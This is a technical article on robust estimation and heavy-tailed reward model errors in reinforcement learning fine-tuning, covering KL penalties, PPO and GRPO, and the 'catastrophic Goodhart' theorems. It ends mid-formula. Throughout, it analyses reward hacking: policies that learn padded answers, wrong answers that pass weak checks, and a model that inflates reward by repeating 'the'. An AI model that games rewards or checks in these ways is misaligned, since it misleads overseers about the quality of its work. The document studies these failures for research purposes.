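# Robust estimation against heavy-tailed reward model errors in reinforcement learning fine-tuning

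## How fine-tuning uses a reward model and where errors enter

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Every scoring procedure makes errors. Most may be small, but the procedure can occasionally give a poor response an enormous score, and training will then make that response more common. Robust statistics deals with data that contain a few extreme values. Its tools include averages that one extreme observation cannot shift far, and caps on how much any single observation counts. Researchers have begun to build these tools into fine-tuning, hoping to limit the effect of heavy-tailed reward errors, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than a bell curve would suggest.

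The *policy* is the language model being trained, which defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The *base policy*, $\pi_0$, is the same model before reinforcement learning starts. It can usually follow instructions already, because developers first train it to imitate good answers.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer, and a statistical model can turn many such choices into scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the method that became standard. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking produced pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. The researchers then trained a reward model on these pairs. They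 used a 6-billion-parameter language model and replaced its final layer so that it returned a single number for a prompt and response.

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% predicted chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Training maximises the probability of the recorded choices by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The scores have no natural zero because this loss depends only on the differences between them.

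Errors enter here in several ways. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that real preferences can be cyclic (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no single score can represent. The formula also leaves very high scores loosely determined, because a lead of six points predicts a win 99.8% of the time and a lead of ten points 99.995%, a difference that is hardly detectable in a dataset of ordinary size. The comparisons also cover responses from earlier versions of the policy, so as training changes the policy, the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its data.

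### Automatic checks

In mathematics and programming, a program can replace the reward model while the rest of the training stays the same. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this procedure "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The program might compare a final answer with an answer key or run the submitted code against unit tests. The reward is a fixed amount (usually 1) if the response passes and 0 if it fails, so when that amount is 1, the average reward is the probability of passing.

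Such checks also err, either by rejecting a correct response (a false negative) or by accepting a wrong one (a false positive). Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and identify four sources of error: the answer key, the step that extracts the answer from the response, the checker or test suite, and any access that lets the policy tamper with the check. The direction of error varies considerably. On the MATH-500 benchmark, one rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model in the same role produced 33.6% false positives.

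A 0-or-1 check can overscore a response by at most one point, whereas a reward model's score may be off by any amount. A bad check is dangerous because it repeats the same mistake. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studies short programming tasks with about three tests each and stresses that a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time the policy writes it. Such errors don't cancel out over many samples, as random ones tend to. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude across their studies that random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the policy can learn to trigger can halt or wreck it.

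### Training a policy on the scores

Whatever its source, the score that training maximises is the *proxy reward*, $U$. The usual objective adds a charge for moving away from the base policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Its main purpose, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, put it, is to limit the damage from reward errors by holding the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model learned. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the exact solution:

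$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{U(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Each response keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the base policy produces some response once in a million draws, and everything else scores about the same. That response fills half of the optimal policy's output once its score leads by $\beta \ln 10^6$, or about $13.8\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 1.4 points is enough. Many training runs do without even this restraint: *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that training on automatic checks often uses little or no KL term, and Zhang set $\beta$ to zero.

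Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, so developers approach the optimum in small steps. They sample responses, score them, and follow the *policy gradient*,

$$\hat g = \text{average of } A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and the *advantage* $A$ is the response's reward relative to some baseline. A positive advantage pushes the probability of the response up and a negative one pushes it down, with a force proportional to its size.

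Repeated steps on the same samples can overshoot. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore tracks the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$ between the current policy's probability and that of the policy that produced the samples, and maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big),$$

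typically with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. For language models the ratio applies token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Once the probability of a well-scored token has risen by 20%, raising it further earns nothing more from that batch. The clip acts on the ratio and leaves $A$ alone, so an absurdly large advantage goes through untouched. At the first step after sampling, moreover, $\rho$ equals 1 and the clip has no effect.

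PPO takes its baseline from a second neural network, often as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dispensed with that network in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and sets

$$A_i = \frac{U_i - \mathrm{mean}(U_1, \dots, U_G)}{\mathrm{std}(U_1, \dots, U_G)}.$$

The DeepSeekMath researchers used 64 responses per question and kept PPO's clipped ratio. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the scores are equal, as *OR Else* (2026) explains.

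It is also possible to exploit a reward model with no training at all. *Best-of-n* sampling draws $n$ responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Its divergence from the base policy has a simple formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which comes to about 0.6 for $n = 4$ and 5.9 for $n = 1000$. (The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.)

### One overscored response

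Let $V$ be the *true utility* of a response, meaning how good it really is by the standard its designers intended. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as

$$U = V + X,$$

so that $X$, the *reward error*, is positive when the score is too high. Suppose a policy answers a question in four ways. A is muddled, B adequate and C good. D is a page of confident padding, the sort of answer that the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* gives as a typical way to score well without being more helpful. The reward model handles A, B and C perfectly and overscores D by ten points.

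| Response | $V$ | $X$ | $U$ | GRPO advantage from $U$ | Advantage if the reward were $V$ | Probability after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, muddled | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.85 | −0.45 | 19.6% |
| B, adequate | 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.57 | +0.45 | 21.0% |
| C, good | 3 | 0 | 3 | −0.28 | +1.34 | 22.5% |
| D, padded | 0 | 10 | 10 | +1.70 | −1.34 | 36.9% |

The last column assumes a toy policy with one parameter per response. The policy starts with a 25% probability on each response, samples each one once, and takes a single gradient step of size 1. The step raises D's probability and lowers the others. Even C, the best answer, becomes less likely, because D's score raises the group mean to 4, which is above C's score. Average proxy reward rises from 4.0 to about 5.0, while average true utility falls from 1.5 to 1.3. In the next round, the policy samples D more often, and D still scores 10.

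The other methods do no better on this example. Best-of-n returns D whenever D is among the draws. In the KL-penalised optimum, the error multiplies D's base probability by $\exp(X/\beta)$, on top of the factor $\exp(V/\beta)$ that D would get without the error. D has 94% of the probability when $\beta = 2$, and still has 42% under the much heavier penalty of $\beta = 10$.

### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

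An *exploit* is a kind of response, like D, whose proxy reward is far above its true utility. *Reward hacking* happens when training raises the proxy reward through exploits. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shift of probability towards outputs that maximise the proxy while degrading the true objective. Usage varies a little, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which deals with automatic checks, calls each accepted wrong answer a hack. *Over-optimisation* is the stretch of training in which further gains in proxy reward lower true utility.

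Over-optimisation is hard to study because measuring it requires $V$, which is usually unavailable for individual responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised policies against the proxies, by PPO and by best-of-n, and measured how the gold reward changed as each policy moved away from its starting point. Many later studies have also used a reward model in place of human judges.

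Gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ for fitted constants that differ between the two methods, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to $n = 1000$, then found that it still held at $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxy models and more comparison data improved gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward reached at a given divergence. Its effect was similar to stopping the run early, though the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

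The fall in true utility is informative about $X$. If $V$ and $X$ were independent and normally distributed, the average true utility among responses with proxy reward $u$ would rise linearly with $u$, with slope $\mathrm{Var}(V)/(\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X))$. Errors would make the gain in true utility smaller but could never turn it into a loss. Gao and colleagues did observe a fall, and they concluded that either the noise has some other distribution or something besides independent noise is involved.

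Newer experiments find the same problem with newer models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. It found that the KL divergence a proxy can usefully support grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the dataset, so each tenfold increase in data adds the same fixed amount. Optimizing beyond that range can do severe damage. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with ordinary PPO, and the proxy reward kept rising as quality collapsed. After one pass through the data, an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the starting model in fewer than 1% of comparisons.

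The reward model returns 10 for D every time, so a larger sample would not remove the error, and 4 is the correct average of the scores it returns. A statistician shown only the scores 1, 2, 3 and 10 would probably suspect the 10 and might use the median, which stays at 2.5 however high the top score is. But D will not stay unusual if each update makes it more common, so it is unclear whether statistics that ignore outliers can protect training from the overscored response.

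## Heavy-tailed error and the limits of a KL penalty

Developers add a KL penalty to keep the policy away from responses like D. It was still the most popular restraint of its kind as of 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). How well the penalty works depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If large errors are rare enough, a policy that stays close to the base policy can gain only a little proxy reward from them. Otherwise, a policy can be almost identical to the base policy and still have an enormous average proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues proved this in a series of theorems that use an exact definition of a heavy tail.

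### Light and heavy tails

Draw a response from the base policy and let $X$ be its reward error. The tail function $\bar F(x) = \Pr(X > x)$ is the probability that the error exceeds $x$. The distribution of $X$ is *heavy-tailed* if

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{sx}\, \bar F(x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0.$$

The tail of a heavy-tailed distribution falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-sx}$, however small $s > 0$ is. Other distributions are *light-tailed*. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, use a marginally broader definition and prove it equivalent to two others. One is that $\mathbb{E}[e^{sX}]$ is infinite for every $s > 0$, and the other is that $-\log \bar F(x)/x$ keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero as $x$ grows. They also warn that usage varies between fields and that some people reserve "heavy-tailed" for distributions with infinite variance.

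The constant $Z(x)$ in the formula for the KL-penalised optimum is the average of $\exp(U/\beta)$ under the base policy, which is $\mathbb{E}[e^{sX}]$ with $X = U$ and $s = 1/\beta$. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, $Z(x)$ is therefore infinite for every $\beta$, and the formula no longer defines a policy.

The normal distribution is light-tailed, since its tail falls roughly as $e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$. The exponential distribution, with tail $e^{-\lambda x}$, is the boundary case and counts as light. The best-known heavy-tailed example is the Pareto distribution, a *power law* with tail

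$$\bar F(x) = (x/x_m)^{-\alpha}, \qquad x \ge x_m,$$

where $x_m$ is the smallest possible value and a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite when $\alpha \le 2$, and so is the mean when $\alpha \le 1$. Most heavy-tailed distributions in practical use are power laws, lognormal distributions (where the logarithm of the variable is normal) or Weibull distributions with a shape parameter below 1, according to Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2011), in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*. A Weibull tail has the form $e^{-x^\theta}$, up to a change of scale.

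| Distribution | $\Pr(X > 10)$ | $\Pr(X > 100)$ | $\Pr(X > 1000)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | $8 \times 10^{-24}$ | $10^{-2174}$ | $10^{-217{,}151}$ |
| Exponential, $e^{-x}$ | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4 \times 10^{-44}$ | $10^{-434}$ |
| Weibull, $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$ | 0.04 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| Pareto, $x^{-3}$ | 0.001 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-9}$ |

The Weibull tail starts above the Pareto tail but falls far below it further out, so a modest sample can easily make the Weibull tail look heavier when it is actually lighter.

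One narrower class that comes up often is the *subexponential* distributions. A distribution is subexponential if, for two independent draws $X_1$ and $X_2$, the ratio $\Pr(X_1 + X_2 > x)/\Pr(X_1 > x)$ tends to 2 as $x$ grows. When such a sum is very large, it is almost always because one term is huge, not because both are fairly large. Power laws, lognormals and Weibulls with $\theta < 1$ are all subexponential. Many statisticians use "sub-exponential" for nearly the opposite property, a tail no heavier than an exponential one.

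A variable is *sub-Weibull* with parameter $\theta$ (unrelated to the policy parameters that share the symbol) if, for some $K > 0$,

$$\Pr(|X| \ge x) \le 2\exp\!\big(-(x/K)^\theta\big) \quad \text{for all } x \ge 0.$$

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention. With $\theta = 2$ the tail is at most as heavy as a normal one, with $\theta = 1$ it is at most exponential, and with $\theta < 1$ it may be heavy. *Sub-Weibull distributions* (Vladimirova, Girard and colleagues, 2019) uses the reciprocal, so its $\theta$ is 1/2 in the normal case and grows as tails get heavier. Under either convention, the condition only bounds the tail from above. A normal variable also satisfies the first convention's condition with $\theta = 1/2$, so a label with $\theta < 1$ doesn't establish that a tail is heavy.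 Every sub-Weibull variable has finite moments of all orders, so the class excludes power laws such as the Pareto distribution, whose higher moments are infinite.

Strictly speaking, no reward model for text has heavy-tailed errors. A model with a limited context window accepts only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum, and a distribution with a maximum is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat an error distribution as heavy-tailed in effect if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. That range can be wide. Mroueh (2024) points out in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that most reward models end in a linear layer whose output has no built-in limit.

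### A high average at almost no cost

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues is about probability distributions over real numbers and does not yet involve a language model. If $Q$ is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target $M$ and any allowance $\epsilon > 0$, there is a distribution $P$ with mean above $M$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) < \epsilon$.

The proof constructs $P$ explicitly from $Q$, after shifting $Q$ so that its mean is zero. Given a number $c$ and a threshold $t$ larger than $c$, $P$ multiplies all probabilities above $t$ by one common factor so that they total $c/t$, and scales down those below $t$ so that they total $1 - c/t$. The values above $t$ then contribute more than $(c/t) \times t = c$ to the mean, and as $t$ grows, the loss from scaling down the rest vanishes. The mean therefore rises by at least $c$ in the limit.

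The ratio of $P$ to $Q$ is constant on each side of the threshold, so the KL divergence has just two terms:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \Big(1 - \frac{c}{t}\Big)\log\frac{1 - c/t}{1 - \bar F(t)} + \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}.$$

The first term goes to zero as $t$ grows, because the numerator and denominator of the fraction both approach 1. The second term is at most $(c/t)\log(1/\bar F(t))$. Under a heavy tail, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ is eventually smaller than $at$ for any positive $a$, so the second term eventually falls below $ac$. Since $a$ can be arbitrarily small, the second term also goes to zero, and so does the divergence.

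The same calculation shows why the exponential distribution is the boundary between light and heavy tails. With tail $e^{-\lambda t}$, the KL divergence needed to raise the mean by $c$ approaches $c\lambda$ as $t$ grows. With a normal tail, it grows with $t$, so extreme values are an inefficient way to raise the mean. With a heavy tail, it falls towards zero as the values become more extreme.

A Pareto distribution with tail probability $x^{-3}$ for $x \geq 1$ has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.87. With $c = 10$ and $t = 10{,}000$, the construction raises the probability of a value above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. This increase adds $0.001 \times \ln 10^9 \approx 0.021$ nats to the KL divergence, and scaling down the rest of the distribution subtracts 0.001, so the total is about 0.02 nats. Values above $t$ average $1.5t = 15{,}000$, so they add 15 to the mean,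 which rises to about 16.5.

| $t$ | Probability above $t$ before | After | KL (nats) | New mean | Largest gain for a normal distribution at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 1.06 | 16.4 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 0.01 | 0.15 | 16.5 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.001 | 0.020 | 16.5 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 16.5 | 0.02 |

The last column assumes a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. At 0.02 nats, the gain under the Pareto distribution is almost ninety times the gain under the normal. The mean can also go well above 16.5. With $c = 1000$ and $t = 10^7$, it exceeds 1,500 at a KL divergence of 0.004 nats.

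A larger $\beta$ doesn't help, because it only favours exploits that are rarer and more extreme. At $\beta = 100$, the distribution with $t = 10{,}000$ gains 15 points and incurs a penalty of 2. At $\beta = 1000$, its penalty would be about 20, which exceeds the gain, but the penalty for the distribution with $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ would be only 0.3.

An upper limit on the score, however, greatly reduces the gain. If the same Pareto distribution stopped at 1,000, the best threshold would add only about 1.3 to the mean at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. If it stopped at 100, the gain would be about 0.25, not much more than in the normal case. For a real reward model, then, the maximum score matters as well as the shape of the tail.

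Zhang and colleagues give a related example for Weibull tails with shape parameter $\theta$. A selector receives $n$ independent draws and returns the largest with probability $c/\log n$, or a random one otherwise, which amounts to occasional best-of-$n$. As $n$ grows, the KL-based measure of how much the choice depends on the draws stays bounded, but the average value returned grows at least as fast as $(\log n)^{1/\theta - 1}$, which increases without limit when $\theta < 1$.

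### What a light tail rules out

Theorem 2 rules this out when $Q$ is light-tailed. In that case, a bound on the KL divergence also bounds the mean of $P$, and the mean of $P$ approaches the mean of $Q$ as the divergence goes to zero.

A standard inequality shows why. For any $s > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[X] \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^{sX}]}{s}.$$

Under a light tail, the expectation on the right is finite for some $s$, and that caps the mean. Under a heavy tail, it is infinite for every $s$, so the inequality gives no cap at all. For a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the best choice of $s$ gives

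$$\mathbb{E}_P[X] - \mathbb{E}_Q[X] \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

This is the source of the last column in the table above. Mroueh proves that the square-root limit holds for any reward whose tails under the base policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. No training algorithm can beat this limit, because it depends only on the base policy's distribution of rewards. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the KL-penalised optimum reaches the limit exactly when the reward is normal.

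### Catastrophic Goodhart

Theorem 3 shows that a policy can produce the distribution $P$, even though a language model outputs tokens rather than scores. The theorem relies on two properties of text generation: adding a given token to a given text always produces the same result, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

Kwa and colleagues apply the construction to whole responses. They multiply the base probability of every response that scores above $t$ by one factor and that of every other response by another. This preserves the relative probabilities of responses with the same score, so the KL divergence between the reweighted and base distributions is the same over responses as over scores. To turn the reweighted distribution into a policy, they set the probability of each next token to its conditional probability under that distribution, given the text so far. The policy then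 generates responses with exactly the reweighted probabilities, and its KL divergence from the base policy is as low as in Theorem 1.

In the Pareto example, such a policy would produce an exploit with a score above 10,000 once in 1,000 responses and otherwise behave almost exactly like the base policy. Someone who read 100 of its responses would have about a 90% chance of seeing no exploit.

Suppose the true utility $V$ is light-tailed and errors make the proxy reward $U$ heavy-tailed. Theorem 3 implies that some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward at a divergence close to zero. Theorem 2, applied to $V$, implies that their average true utility approaches that of the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. The argument does not require error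 and utility to be independent.

"Catastrophic" here means that optimising does no better than not optimising at all, though it need not do worse. Avoiding a worse result depends on $V$ having a light lower tail as well. If an exploit with a score of 10,000 also reduced true utility by 10,000, producing it once in 1,000 responses would lower average true utility by 10.

### Light-tailed errors that are independent of utility

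Theorem 4 gives a hopeful result for the case where $V$ and $X$ are light-tailed and independent, and $V$ has no upper limit. The average true utility of the KL-penalised optimum then grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero.

A formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues gives a quick way to see this. When a policy is optimal for the proxy reward, its gain in true utility over the base policy is

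$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(V,\; e^{U/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{U/\beta}\big]}.$$

Since $U = V + X$, the factor $e^{U/\beta}$ is the product of $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$. If $X$ is independent of $V$, the $X$ factor cancels from the numerator and denominator of the expected true utility, which is therefore the same as with a perfect reward at the same $\beta$. However, reaching that utility takes more divergence, because some of it goes towards raising $X$. If $V$ and $X$ are both standard normal and $\beta = 0.5$, true utility rises by 2 at a divergence of 4 nats, while a perfect reward would achieve the same rise with 2 nats.

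The theorem assumes only light tails, but its limit requires a stronger condition. Suppose $V$ is standard normal and $X$ has the light exponential tail $e^{-x}$. At $\beta = 1.01$, the optimal policy has an average true utility of 0.99 and an average error of 101. As $\beta$ falls to 1, the error grows without limit while true utility approaches 1. For $\beta$ below 1, there is no optimal policy because $\mathbb{E}[e^{X/\beta}]$ is infinite. True utility can keep growing only if the error's tail falls faster than every exponential, as a normal tail does. *Exponential tilting of subweibull distributions* (2024) calls a variable "strictly" subexponential (in the light-tailed sense) if $\mathbb{E}[e^{sX}]$ is finite for every $s$, and "broadly" subexponential if it is finite only for $s$ up to some limit.

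Independence is the more doubtful assumption. In the four-response example, every score was at most 10, so the tail was as light as it could reasonably be, but true utility still fell because the overscored response was also the worst. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence probably fails in practice. Their tests found open reward models consistent with light tails, yet Gao and colleagues had seen true utility fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that high-error responses tend to have features that people dislike, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues find that the shortfall from training on an inaccurate reward grows exponentially with the size of the errors and with $1/\beta$, so a weak penalty can lead to a large shortfall even without a heavy tail.

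### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorems on heavy tails show that bad policies exist, but they do not show that training leads to them. In the Pareto example, the base policy would produce a response scoring above 10,000 once in a trillion draws. Ten million draws from the base policy would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including such a response, and their highest score would typically be a little over 200. Policy gradients can only reinforce responses that the policy samples, so training would have to reach the extreme exploits by first reinforcing milder ones.

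Kwa and colleagues caution that the near-zero-divergence policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that the outcome depends on the dynamics of training. They think it more likely that proxy reward and divergence would grow together, which could let true utility grow too. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that, on a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-$n$ came close to the theoretical limit on reward at a given divergence, but PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimisation stayed substantially below it. A theorem about the best available policy may therefore be of little use in predicting what an ordinary training run produces.

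Kwa and colleagues provide the one direct demonstration, using an artificial error. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with PPO. They treated a reward model's score as the true utility and formed the proxy reward by adding a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the policy wrote reasonable text with more instances of "the" than usual. Later its responses contained a very large number of them, and the proxy reward passed one billion, even though the software adjusted the KL penalty throughout training to target a divergence of 0.5.

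Training can find a heavy-tailed exploit when there is an easy path to it. Here each additional "the" raised the reward a little, whereas an exploit requiring one exact string of characters would be much harder to reach. The resulting policy differs from the one in the proof because the exploit dominated the text instead of appearing in a tiny share of responses. The researchers add that the result depends on the training settings and that clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

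Kwa and colleagues are more pessimistic about capping the divergence. Many developers adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target, as in the Pythia run. By Theorem 2, a cap on the divergence also caps true utility if $V$ is light-tailed, and they think utility would probably end up near the base policy's level. They imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it uses an exploit, and how extreme the exploit is. Raising either of the first two increases the divergence. Once exploits supply most of the proxy reward, lowering quality reduces the reward very little, while using the exploit less often reduces it a lot. An optimiser would therefore give up quality to make the exploits more extreme. The Pareto numbers fit this account. If $V$ were normal with a standard deviation of 0.87, using 0.02 nats of divergence to improve quality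 would raise the reward by at most 0.17 points, while using them on exploits could raise it by 15 or more. This argument concerns only what training would reward, though, and the same doubt remains about whether training would ever sample the exploits.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but the bound must apply to the score of each response rather than to the average. Mroueh shows that if every score lies between $-B$ and $B$, the average can rise by at most $B\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, so scores between −1 and 1 allow a gain of no more than 0.2 for 0.02 nats. Suppose developers instead put the average reward through a function that levels off, such as a sigmoid, and subtract a KL penalty. A policy with rare exploits can get close to the ceiling at almost no divergence, which leaves only the penalty to optimise. Every near-optimal policy then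 stays close to the base policy and has about the same true utility.

Bounding the reward can also introduce error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Financial returns really are heavy-tailed, so an agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. In other settings the harm can be small, and researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

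Bounding the reward does not prevent ordinary exploits. An automatic check that returns 0 or 1 cannot produce catastrophic Goodhart in the technical sense, because the average reward cannot exceed 1. But at $\beta = 0.1$, a wrong answer that passes the check has odds, relative to any answer that fails, that are $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times higher under the KL-penalised optimum than under the reference policy.

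## What selecting high scores achieves under different errors

Selection can be studied without knowing which policy training would find. One draws responses from the base policy, keeps those with the highest scores, and examines their true utility. Kwa and colleagues model this by conditioning on a proxy reward $U$ of at least $t$ and tracking the average true utility as $t$ rises. Best-of-n is similar, with a threshold that rises as $n$ grows. Results about selection probably carry over to training to some degree, since Gao and colleagues saw true utility rise and then fall under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

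### Independent errors

Suppose that the error $X$ and the true utility $V$ are independent. Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues gives conditions under which

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V],$$

so that the strictest selection achieves nothing. $V$ must have a finite mean, $X$ must be subexponential (in the heavy-tailed sense), and the tail of $V$ must be lighter than that of $X$ by more than a linear factor: $t^p \bar F_V(t)/\bar F_X(t) \to 0$ for some $p > 1$.

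The proof relies on heavy tails decaying slowly. Conditioning on $U \ge t$ multiplies the weight of each utility level $v$ by $\Pr(X \ge t - v)$, the chance that the error makes up the difference. With the Pareto tail $x^{-3}$, an error above 99 is only 3% more likely than an error above 100, so a response that is one unit better is barely more likely to reach a score of 100. Moderate utilities therefore keep their relative weights. The rest of the proof shows that extreme utilities contribute nothing in the limit, because very bad responses need an even larger error, utilities near $t$ are much rarer than errors of that size, and a single huge error is more likely than a sizeable error combined with a sizeable utility.

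With a standard normal error, that one unit gives an advantage of more than a factor of $10^{43}$. Theorem 6 covers such cases. If $\bar F_X(t+1)/\bar F_X(t) \to 0$, then $\mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V \ge t]$ grows without limit for any $V$ with a finite mean and no upper bound. Exponential errors fail this condition because their ratio is constant. When $V$ is standard normal and $X$ has tail $e^{-x}$, the average utility under conditioning approaches 1 as $t$ grows, the same limit as for the KL-penalised optimum.

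*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post that later grew into the paper, explains that when error and utility are both normal, a high total most likely contains some of each. If both have heavy tails instead, it most likely comes almost entirely from whichever has the heavier tail.

Independence also guarantees that selecting high scores is never worse, on average, than choosing at random. For any fixed error $x$, the condition $U \ge t$ becomes $V \ge t - x$, and discarding the lowest values of $V$ cannot reduce its average. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical companion to that post, proves the result with this argument.

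### The hazard slope

Many kinds of true utility have an upper limit, since an answer to a mathematics problem cannot be better than correct. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse best-of-n for bounded utility and independent error. Their answer depends on the *hazard slope* of the error density $p$,

$$\psi(x) = -\frac{d}{dx} \log p(x),$$

which measures how fast the density falls, in proportional terms, at an error of size $x$.

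A score of $s$ has competing explanations. The response may be mediocre with a large error, or one unit better with an error one unit smaller. The smaller error is likelier by a factor of about $e^{\psi(s)}$, so a steep slope favours the better response. When utility is either 0 or 1, the relation is exact:

$$\log \frac{\Pr(V=1 \mid U=s)}{\Pr(V=0 \mid U=s)} = \log \frac{\Pr(V=1)}{\Pr(V=0)} + \int_{s-1}^{s} \psi(x)\, dx.$$

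If $\psi(x)$ approaches a limit $\lambda$ as $x$ grows, the average utility of best-of-n approaches

$$m(\lambda) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[V e^{\lambda V}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda V}]}$$

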